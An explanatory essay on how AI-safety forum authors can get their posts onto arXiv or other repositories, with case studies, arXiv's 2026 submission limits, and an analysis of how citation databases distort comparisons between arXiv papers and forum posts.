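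arXiv advises choosing an endorser who knows both the author and the subject. Failing that, the author can look up papers from the new paper's own bibliography. Each abstract page has a link that shows which of its authors can endorse. An endorser must have written enough papers in the field, counting only those submitted between three months and five years ago. The author sends the chosen person a six-character code, ideally with a draft. Endorsers don't have to verify the results, but they should check that the paper suits the field. arXiv asks authors not to email large numbers of them at once.

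Working with an established co-author is probably easier. The co-author can submit the paper, and the newcomer can then claim it with a password that arXiv provides.

### Submission and moderation

DavidHolmes said uploading a finished paper usually took him less than 15 minutes. Volunteer moderators can then accept, move or decline the paper, but they don't give feedback on its content.

arXiv's moderators are overloaded. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024, along with almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small group of authors for many of the low-quality papers and said that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

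On 1 October 2026 arXiv responded by limiting each author to two new submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out a reasonable rate. According to The Insider, refused papers count towards the limit, and a joint paper counts only for the person who uploads it.

An author with 50 suitable posts would therefore need at least 25 months to upload them all separately. The limit also makes it harder for one person to submit papers for the whole community, which several forum users had suggested to save researchers' time. That person could upload only two papers a month, and arXiv asks endorsers not to endorse people who submit on behalf of others. A service that formats papers but has authors upload their own would avoid both problems.

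A hasty submission that fails also uses up half of the month's allowance, and arXiv tells authors with earlier refusals to expect closer scrutiny. Authors can appeal a refusal under the current rules, contrary to one LessWrong commenter's claim, but arXiv may require that a conventional journal accept the paper before it considers the appeal. The decision on the appeal is final.

arXiv treats an announced paper as a permanent part of the scholarly record and considers removing it only if the submitter had no legal right to license it. Authors can upload corrected versions, but after the fifth they are limited to one a week. Anyone used to editing a forum post on the day it goes up would do better to let forum readers find the mistakes before submitting to arXiv.

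### How forum authors have fared

The best-known refusal involved Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally. In August 2022 he published a forum post about *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts to get new ones right. Nanda had trained a small network to do modular addition, the arithmetic used on a clock face, and worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network treated numbers as rotations around a circle and used trigonometric identities to add them.

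Nanda printed the post to a PDF and submitted it. arXiv refused it as a "Blog post", a type of content it doesn't accept. Commenters who knew the work thought the formatting was to blame, and Hendrycks reported that Dietterich, then an arXiv moderator, had a good impression of the content. Nanda paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX and resubmitted it. arXiv refused that version too, without a specific explanation.

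The research did reach arXiv in January 2023, as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, a paper by Nanda and four co-authors. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted it that year. The paper added measures that track the network's gradual progress towards the algorithm during training, before its performance suddenly improves. It also had more authors than the post, including a university professor. Any of these changes might have led arXiv to accept it, so it is unclear why arXiv refused the LaTeX version. The case does show that arXiv can refuse a typeset copy of a strong post and later accept a new paper on the same research.

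Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, had a similar experience with a longer work. He hired someone to turn his introductory series on the safety of brain-like AI into a PDF, which arXiv refused without giving a reason. Byrnes put it on OSF, a free repository for research, and was satisfied with that. He guessed the problem could have been the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the unusual mix of subjects with little mathematics. arXiv may also have refused the series because it was an introduction, and arXiv dislikes textbooks.

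Other authors had no trouble. DavidHolmes reported no problems or delays with any of his 28 papers, but his experience was in other fields and is weak evidence of how moderators treat alignment work. David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, had put several alignment papers on arXiv, some without an affiliation, including one he considered poor. Another commenter said moderators had refused AI safety work and disliked independent researchers, but Manheim had never encountered this.

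Formatting alone doesn't explain which submissions arXiv accepted. Manheim's group posted a long report on modelling AI risk on arXiv that wasn't in LaTeX and used screenshots for its diagrams. Someone else formatted a Word document to look like LaTeX, and arXiv accepted the PDF. These are a handful of volunteered stories, almost certainly not a representative sample, and they mostly predate the current surge in submissions, so we can't use them to estimate an acceptance rate.

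Issa Rice wrote an Alignment Forum post about why people work on the theoretical foundations of AI agents, then turned it into an arXiv paper with Manheim. Rice logged 89 hours on the conversion. Manheim estimated his own work at a further 20 to 60 hours and the total at about 150. Their separate figures add up to between 109 and 149 hours, so his total is at the top of that range, unless it also includes the time spent writing the post.

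Rice guessed that writing the original had taken less than 20 hours, so the conversion seems to have taken several times as long as the post. That guess leaves out most of the reading and thinking, which Rice had done during an earlier project. Some of the extra time went into added text, figures and citations, which Manheim thought were valuable. Manheim didn't see the same value in changing to a scholarly style or struggling with LaTeX margins.

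A paper by Manheim and Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it, took a similar effort. It grew out of a post by Garrabrant, and Manheim estimated that the two of them and their helpers spent about a hundred hours extending, typesetting and polishing it. The risk-modelling report, by contrast, took a few dozen extra hours of editing, for which the group paid a couple of thousand dollars. The project had already taken at least a thousand hours, so much of the material for a formal report existed.

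An author who isn't starting from a long report should probably allow two or three weeks of full-time work. Brauner suggested that a post could sometimes be put on arXiv in under an hour, but other users called this misleading. He replied that he meant posts that already look like papers, which do exist.

### Whether it is worth the effort

The main benefit is a wider readership. An arXiv paper appears in academic searches and in newsletters that cover new preprints, and its visible citation count can grow and attract more readers. One commenter, who had prepared evidence summaries for governments and companies as a research consultant, said these summaries almost always left out work that wasn't in Google Scholar or a publication repository. Some authors don't want the extra readers because they worry that their work could speed up the development of dangerous AI.

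arXiv has no comment section, so a reader who finds only the paper will miss any criticism under the post. The forum version can stay online, however, and the paper can link to it. The loss is greatest when the comments contain a correction that the author never put into the paper.

David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, went further than Brauner and argued for publication at machine learning conferences. In a forum post, he combined several conversations with safety researchers outside academia into one. They told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Krueger answered that they were missing people they didn't know, some of whom might have useful expertise, at a time when machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety. When the researchers said they had no time or motivation to write papers, he concluded that funders should make grants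 conditional on work that outsiders can read and assess.

Krueger also suggested, in a comment he called cynical, that not publishing creates a "moat": people who want to work on a topic have to go through the few researchers who know it, and those researchers face less competition. Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, and that it may be easier to read than a paper. Another argued that authors who skip academic publication are more exposed, because others can take their ideas and get the credit. Krueger replied that he was only describing the effect of researchers' incentives and wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives.

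Byrnes raised the more serious objection, that the time spent on publishing could be better used. He thought that for some projects, getting the results into a conference would cut the amount of research by half or more, especially if it influenced which problems people chose. Academics who care about AI risk were already explaining it to their colleagues, and he expected good ideas to spread through them. He had reached neuroscientists through conversations and informal writing, and believed that more of them knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time on peer-reviewed papers. Another reader asked why funders should push a few more people towards publication when thousands of researchers already have to publish to get funded.

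Manheim replied that authors who weigh only the benefit to themselves will publish too little, because most of a paper's benefit goes to other people. He also thought that forum authors often overestimate their progress, and that a reviewer would quickly notice when a post repeated existing work or hadn't been thought through. He granted that Byrnes managed well without papers but considered him unusually active in seeking out other scientists. He said that early-career researchers without a doctorate would find it harder to be taken seriously if they had no publication record.

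Nobody in the discussion measured how much research a paper displaces or how much others gain from it, so the disagreement rests on personal experience. Some of it also comes from treating conference submission and posting to arXiv as one decision. Byrnes's estimate concerns conference papers, which involve reviewers, deadlines and pressure to choose suitable topics. Manheim recommended starting with arXiv, which offers many of the same benefits without peer review, though with less feedback. For someone with a finished experiment, posting to arXiv takes closer to Rice's 89 hours than to half a research programme, so Byrnes's argument is much weaker there.

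That compromise no longer works for literature reviews and position papers in computer science, because arXiv now requires peer review for them. Researchers who write such posts face the full burden that Byrnes described, so his case is stronger for them now than when he made it.

### Other places to put a paper

An author can avoid arXiv's moderation by using another repository or a personal website. The Open Science Framework (OSF), where Byrnes put his series, accepts work from any discipline. PhilPapers, a philosophy index with an archive for papers, could suit posts on decision theory or ethics. One commenter recommended it for its milder moderation.

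Many universities also run repositories for their own researchers. In 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not been peer reviewed. The Stanford Digital Repository then advertised itself to computer scientists, offering Stanford authors an immediate DOI for such papers.

| Place | Work once the PDF is ready | Main obstacle | Google Scholar record | Semantic Scholar record |
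|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Endorsement for newcomers, then a short form | Moderators may refuse it | Very likely | Very likely |
| Author's own website | Upload the file and link to it | None | Likely if the layout is right | Uncertain, even on request |
| OSF | Account and a short form | Repository's own rules | Likely | Possible |
| PhilPapers | Account and a short form | Must be philosophy | Likely | Uncertain |
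| University repository | Upload through the library | Only for its own researchers | Likely | Possible |

The entries on indexing, except those for arXiv, are inferences from how the databases collect papers. A DOI helps with Semantic Scholar mainly if the repository registers it with Crossref, and not every repository does. The simplest way to check whether a repository is indexed is to search both databases for a few of its older papers.

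The table leaves out the writing, which took most of the time in Rice's case. With the alternatives, the author avoids arXiv's moderators and still has to convert the post, but the conversion can be lighter. A post with a title page, an abstract and a proper bibliography might take a day or two to prepare and could be enough for Google Scholar, even if arXiv would refuse it as a blog post. This is a reasonable choice for an older post that people already cite, if the author wants a stable record and doesn't plan to extend the research.

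## Reading citation counts when only some posts are on arXiv

Works with an arXiv version tend to show more citations than works that exist only as forum posts. arXiv may have brought the research new readers, or researchers may put their best work there. But databases also count references to arXiv papers far more reliably than references to posts, so some of the gap may not reflect a difference in influence.

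### Four reasons for a higher count

One reason is *recovered references*, which are earlier citations of the post that the database can count now that the arXiv version has given the work a record. This works best when the post and the paper share a title. A citing paper older than the arXiv version is a sign of a recovered reference. If the version dates from June 2024 and its "Cited by" list includes a paper from 2022, that paper probably cited the post. It's worth checking the 2022 paper's bibliography, since authors sometimes add references when they revise a preprint.

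An arXiv version can also attract new readers, who find the paper in an academic search and cite it. If it does, total references to the research, in either form, should rise faster than for similar posts that stayed on the forum. A full-text search can measure this, but a database count can't, because that count would rise even without new readers. Citations from papers that mention no other forum posts also suggest new readers. The extra references may still overstate the extra influence. Bornmann and Leibel cite a survey of 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their citations, 54% of which had little or no influence on the person who made them.

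*Selection* may also affect the comparison. Converting a post can take weeks, so authors tend to choose their stronger or more academic work, which people might have cited more anyway. If selection is a factor, the converted posts will have been referenced more often than other posts of the same age even before they went on arXiv.

Finally, *transfer* happens when someone who would have cited the post cites the paper instead. The research gains no references, but the database counts more of them because it covers the paper well. Transfer shows up in bibliographies when older papers cite the post and newer ones cite the arXiv version. Anyone who looked only at the post's record would see new citations dwindle, even if as many people as ever were using the idea.

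### How much the counting alone can do

Let $r_i$ be the number of references that papers make to work $i$, and let $c_i$ be its capture rate, the share of those references that a database counts as citations. The observed count for a group of $n$ works is

$$O = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i c_i$$

Suppose two research groups, Alder and Birch, have ten works each (the groups and all their numbers are invented). Every work has 20 references, so each group has 200. The database captures 0.9 of the references to a work with an arXiv version and 0.1 of the references to a work without one. Alder has put eight of its works on arXiv, and Birch has put two there:

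$$O_{\text{Alder}} = 8 \times 20 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 20 \times 0.1 = 148$$

$$O_{\text{Birch}} = 2 \times 20 \times 0.9 + 8 \times 20 \times 0.1 = 52$$

Alder seems to have almost three times Birch's influence, although other researchers cite the two groups equally often.

Now suppose that an arXiv version also brings in new readers and raises a work's references from 20 to 30.

| | Alder | Birch | Alder's total as a multiple of Birch's |
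|---|---|---|---|
| References made, without new readers | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Citations counted, without new readers | 148 | 52 | 2.8 |
| References made, with new readers | 280 | 220 | 1.3 |
| Citations counted, with new readers | 220 | 70 | 3.1 |

Alder now has a real lead, but the counts make it look much bigger than it is.

With the same numbers, an author would see a post's count rise from 2 to 27 once it had an arXiv version. Of the 25 extra citations, 16 would come from the database capturing more of the original 20 references. The other 9 would come from the 10 new references, and only these 9 could be credited to arXiv's readers.

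Selection could produce the same table. Suppose arXiv brings in no new readers, but both groups chose to convert works that would have had 30 references anyway. The true totals are again 280 and 220, and the database counts are again 220 and 70. An author deciding whether to convert a post would want to know which explanation is right, but can't tell from the counts whether converting adds ten references per work or none.

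The example also assumes that the database combines references to the paper and the post in a single record. If it keeps two records, and 12 of a work's 20 references are to the paper and 8 are to the post, the expected counts are 10.8 for the paper and 0.8 for the post. The total is 11.6, compared with 18 when all 20 references go to one well-captured record.

Dividing a count by the capture rate corrects it tolerably well for arXiv papers, but the result is almost useless for posts. For an arXiv paper, a small error in the rate changes the estimate little, since a count of 18 implies 20 references at a rate of 0.9 and 22.5 at 0.8. For a post, a count of 2 implies 20 references at a rate of 0.1, but 40 at 0.05 and only 10 at 0.2. Chance also distorts the estimate. If the database had an independent one-in-ten chance of counting each of a post's 20 references, about 12% of such posts would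 show no citations, and dividing zero by the capture rate still gives zero. For a post without a record, the only way to correct the count is to search for the uncounted references.

### The Goodhart taxonomy

Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, published on 30 December 2017, shows how hard it is to separate the four effects in practice. It divides Goodhart's law into at least four ways a measure can fail once people aim for it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. David Manheim then helped him turn the post into a more detailed paper, as Garrabrant explained in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2018). The ten-page *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reached arXiv on 13 March 2018.

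In a 2022 LessWrong discussion about posting to arXiv, Manheim said that a paper he had pushed for, rather than just a post, had 7 citations in its first year and 50 more since then. He thought the exposure had been well worth it.

Probably very few of those 57 citations are recovered references. The post had been public for only 73 days when the paper appeared, so few authors had time to cite it before then. The titles are also too different for software to connect them. Their similarity score is about 0.2, and the rule that Lo and colleagues published for S2ORC requires a score above 0.8.

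The citations listed in IDEAS, an index of economics research, are better evidence that Manheim and Garrabrant's paper reached new readers. The paper probably appears there because they cross-listed it under general finance. IDEAS lists six works that cite it, including a report on financial regulation for the European Systemic Risk Board and a journal article about instruments in nuclear power plants. People who write about these subjects seem unlikely to have come across the idea on LessWrong, though nobody has asked them. One of the six is another paper by Manheim, so not every citation came from a new reader.

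Selection is harder to judge. Manheim mentioned two other pieces of forum work he had helped put on arXiv, the report on modelling AI risk and the paper that grew out of Issa Rice's post. He said Google had not yet recorded any citations of either. An arXiv version clearly doesn't guarantee citations. But both papers had appeared only the year before, and the Goodhart paper was also slow to gather citations, so their lack of citations isn't strong evidence that the Goodhart paper was a better choice for arXiv.

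Some citations have almost certainly shifted from the original post to the paper. Manheim and Garrabrant credit the post in their abstract and list it in their bibliography, so a later author can cite the paper alone and leave readers to find the post from there. A count of references to Garrabrant's post would therefore understate how widely people use his four categories. Someone could estimate the shift by checking whether each citing work lists the paper, the post or both.

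CitEc's *David Manheim : Citation Profile*, updated in May 2026, lists only 7 citations for the paper, compared with Manheim's earlier count of 57. But CitEc and IDEAS both belong to RePEc, a network that covers economics, so their figures leave out most of the AI literature and don't show that citations fell. The match between CitEc's figure and Manheim's first-year figure is a coincidence. Manheim apparently used Google's figures, so his 57 should be compared with the paper's current Google Scholar count, which is unconfirmed.

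### Risks from learned optimization

The other well-known example is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term *mesa-optimization* for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. MIRI's page for the paper lists arXiv, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong as places to read it.

This paper's citation count doesn't show how much putting a forum post on arXiv increases its citations. On LessWrong, Hubinger and colleagues describe the posts as "a sequence version of the paper", with each post corresponding to a different section, so they adapted the paper for the forum. The paper and the posts also came out at about the same time, so there was no long period when people could cite only the posts. Without one, we can't tell how many of the paper's readers would have cited the posts if there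 had been no paper.

The count for the arXiv version may still miss some references to this research. The sequence is called *Risks from Learned Optimization*, without the last five words of the paper's title. Under the S2ORC rule, the two titles score

$$S = \frac{2 \times 29}{29 + 61} \approx 0.64$$

so a reference to the sequence wouldn't match the paper. The title on MIRI's page shortens "Machine Learning" to "ML" but keeps the rest, and it scores about 0.83, which is enough. An author who abbreviates two words would keep the link, while one who correctly copies the sequence's title would lose it. References to individual posts have the same problem if the posts have titles of their own.

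To count citations of the research as a whole, someone would have to search for the paper, the sequence and each post, then count each citing paper only once.

### When databases group, split or misdate versions

Google Scholar's policy is to group the versions of a work and pool their citations. In *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar*, Martin Monperrus suggests that it counts files as one work if their content is very similar, even if their addresses, names and formats differ. He warns that this is a guess and that Google's guidelines don't seem to match what its software does.

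If he is right, an arXiv version that closely follows a post has a good chance of being merged into the post's record, provided Google has indexed the post's text, since a citation-only record has no text to compare. A paper that greatly expands a post, as Manheim and Garrabrant's did, is more likely to get a separate record.

Databases are sometimes right to list a forum post and a later paper separately. Neel Nanda wrote the forum post on grokking with Tom Lieberum, but the later arXiv paper had five authors and new results. A database that merged them would credit the other three authors with citations of a post they didn't write. But it makes sense to combine the two counts when assessing Nanda's research on grokking.

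Combining the records for a post and its arXiv version means merging their lists of citing papers and counting each citing paper once. If the post has 6 citations and the arXiv version has 14, but 3 papers cite both, then 17 papers cite the research. "All versions" in Google Scholar shows which copies Google has already grouped, so the searcher can avoid combining them again.

Citing papers can also have more than one version. The IDEAS list of works citing Manheim and Garrabrant includes *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper about AI and existential risk, as a working paper from a university in Vienna. CitEc lists the same title as an arXiv paper. If CitEc counted both versions, that would explain why it gives 7 citations while IDEAS lists 6 works, but the two sites may instead have updated at different times.

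Web addresses don't reliably show which references are to the same post. Manheim and Garrabrant cite Garrabrant's post with an address on lesserwrong.com, a domain LessWrong used while testing a new version of the site. They also cite a 2014 post by Gregory Lewis with two addresses, one on LessWrong and one on his own blog. The LessWrong address is in an older format without the 17-character identifier, so a search for the identifier would miss the reference.

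Dates can also differ between databases. IDEAS dates the Goodhart paper to 2018, when it first appeared on arXiv, and CitEc dates it to 2019, when it was last revised. Hubinger and his co-authors put the first version of the learned optimization paper on arXiv on 5 June 2019 and the third on 1 December 2021. The computer science bibliography dblp dates the paper to 2019, but Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists it under 2021, probably because of the third version.

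A two-year error in a paper's date distorts its citations per year. In 2026, a paper from 2019 is seven years old, but if it is dated 2021, it appears to be five, and its citations per year look 40% higher. The wrong date could also put the paper in a study meant to cover only work published since 2020.

A post that reaches arXiv years later has two correct dates. People could cite the idea from the forum date, but databases could start counting citations reliably only from the arXiv date. A comparison of two works should use the same kind of date for both.

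### Whether preprints raise citations

Many researchers have asked whether papers with preprints get more citations. A recent example, *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), examined all 1,066 papers from eleven years of a Brazilian AI conference. It took citation counts from Google Scholar and used Semantic Scholar to find out which papers were also on arXiv. The results below are for papers at least three years old.

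| | Papers | Mean citations | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an arXiv version | 44 | 13.2 | 10 |
| Without one | 650 | 8.5 | 4 |

If the two sets of papers had the same distribution of citations, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 5 times in 100,000. The difference remained when Almeida and colleagues removed every paper with at least 100 citations, so a few famous papers can't explain it. In one sentence of their review of earlier studies, they write that openness brings no robust citation advantage, but their own results and conclusion contradict this for arXiv.

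Age probably doesn't explain the difference either. None of the conference's 2015 papers had an arXiv version, while 10% of its 2025 papers did, so the papers with arXiv versions were probably newer on average and had less time to collect citations.

The study still can't show that arXiv caused the difference, because authors chose whether to post their papers. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that people who use arXiv may be a particular subset of the community. For example, they may belong to better-connected laboratories or work on more popular subjects. Empirical papers also had a median of 6 citations, compared with 4 for papers proposing a new model or algorithm. If empirical papers were more likely to be on arXiv, that would account for part of the difference.

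Other researchers have tried to deal with self-selection by matching each paper with a similar one that differs in the feature they want to study. Almeida and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Goyal and others that used matching and estimated that papers gained about 20% more citations after their authors created a GitHub repository. But matching can account only for measured differences, such as subject, year and number of authors, and one paper in a pair may still contain a much better idea.

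These results don't transfer easily to forum posts. Every paper in the Brazilian study had been peer reviewed and published in conference proceedings, so it probably had a Google Scholar record whether or not it was on arXiv. Recovered references should therefore account for little of the difference in that study, but they could account for the largest part of it when forum posts are involved. The citation gap between arXiv works and forum posts could easily be much wider than the one Almeida and colleagues found, even if arXiv brought in no new readers.

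The conference's proceedings are behind paywalls, and Almeida and colleagues suspect that this holds back citations. For someone without a subscription, a preprint may be the only way to read the paper. But anyone can already read a LessWrong post for free, so an arXiv version can increase its citations only by making the work easier to find or more respectable to cite.

Selection is probably stronger on the forums too. The Brazilian authors had already written their papers, and putting one on arXiv took little extra work. A forum author may have to spend weeks converting a post into a paper and then get it past arXiv's moderators, so the few posts that reach arXiv are likely to be unusual. Multiplying a post's citations by 2.5, the ratio of the two medians in the Brazilian study, would therefore not predict how many citations an arXiv version would receive.

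A randomised trial would give a better answer. Researchers could find 60 posts suitable for arXiv whose authors are willing to convert them, pick 30 at random, and pay for the conversions. Two or three years later, they would search the full texts of papers for references to all 60, counting citations of either the post or the paper. They should compare all 30 chosen posts with the other 30, even if arXiv refuses some of the papers, because leaving out the refused ones would reintroduce selection bias.

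A cheaper study could use posts that were on a forum for several years before they reached arXiv. Researchers would count how often papers cited the research before and after the move, then compare the change with that for similar posts that never moved, over the same years. This would be weaker evidence than a trial, because an author may have moved a post to arXiv because interest in it was already growing. The study would still separate new citations from ones that the database had previously missed.

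### Comparing authors and organisations

Anyone comparing two researchers or organisations should start by listing each piece of research on one line with all its versions. The learned optimization paper and its sequence would share a line, and so would Garrabrant's post and the paper he wrote with Manheim, with a note that the paper has two authors. Otherwise, an organisation could appear more productive because it publishes everything twice.

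Works without a database record should be listed separately, with a dash instead of a citation count. Entering zeros would lower the averages of authors with more forum posts. The summary should include the number of unrecorded works, because a total of 50 citations means something different if it covers only two of an author's ten works than if it covers all of them.

Readers should compare the remaining works with others in the same format. In the first version of the invented example, Alder's total is 148 and Birch's is 52, but both groups have 18 counted citations per arXiv work and 2 per forum post. The apparent gap comes entirely from how many works each group put on arXiv.

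This comparison can mislead if the groups chose their arXiv papers differently. If Birch converted only its two best works while Alder converted nearly everything, Birch could have the higher average per arXiv paper without being the better group. The report should give the share of works on arXiv next to the averages. Comparing papers on similar subjects from the same years would also help.

Averages can also mislead, because a few works usually receive a large share of the citations. In the data that Almeida and colleagues collected, the 43 papers from the University of Campinas averaged 28.9 citations, compared with 6.3 for the 190 papers from the University of São Paulo. But one Campinas paper, on a language model for Portuguese, had 1,008 citations. Without it, the Campinas average would be about 5.6, slightly below São Paulo's. A median or a full list of works would show this.

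All the counts should come from the same database on the same day. Otherwise they can be inconsistent, as with the Goodhart paper, which had 57 citations in a 2022 count and 7 in a 2026 count.

If the decision is important, the forum posts also need a full-text search. For one job candidate, a searcher can feasibly search for every post. For two organisations with hundreds of posts each, a random sample of perhaps 20 from each would be enough, if the searcher uses the same method for both and neither organisation picks the posts.
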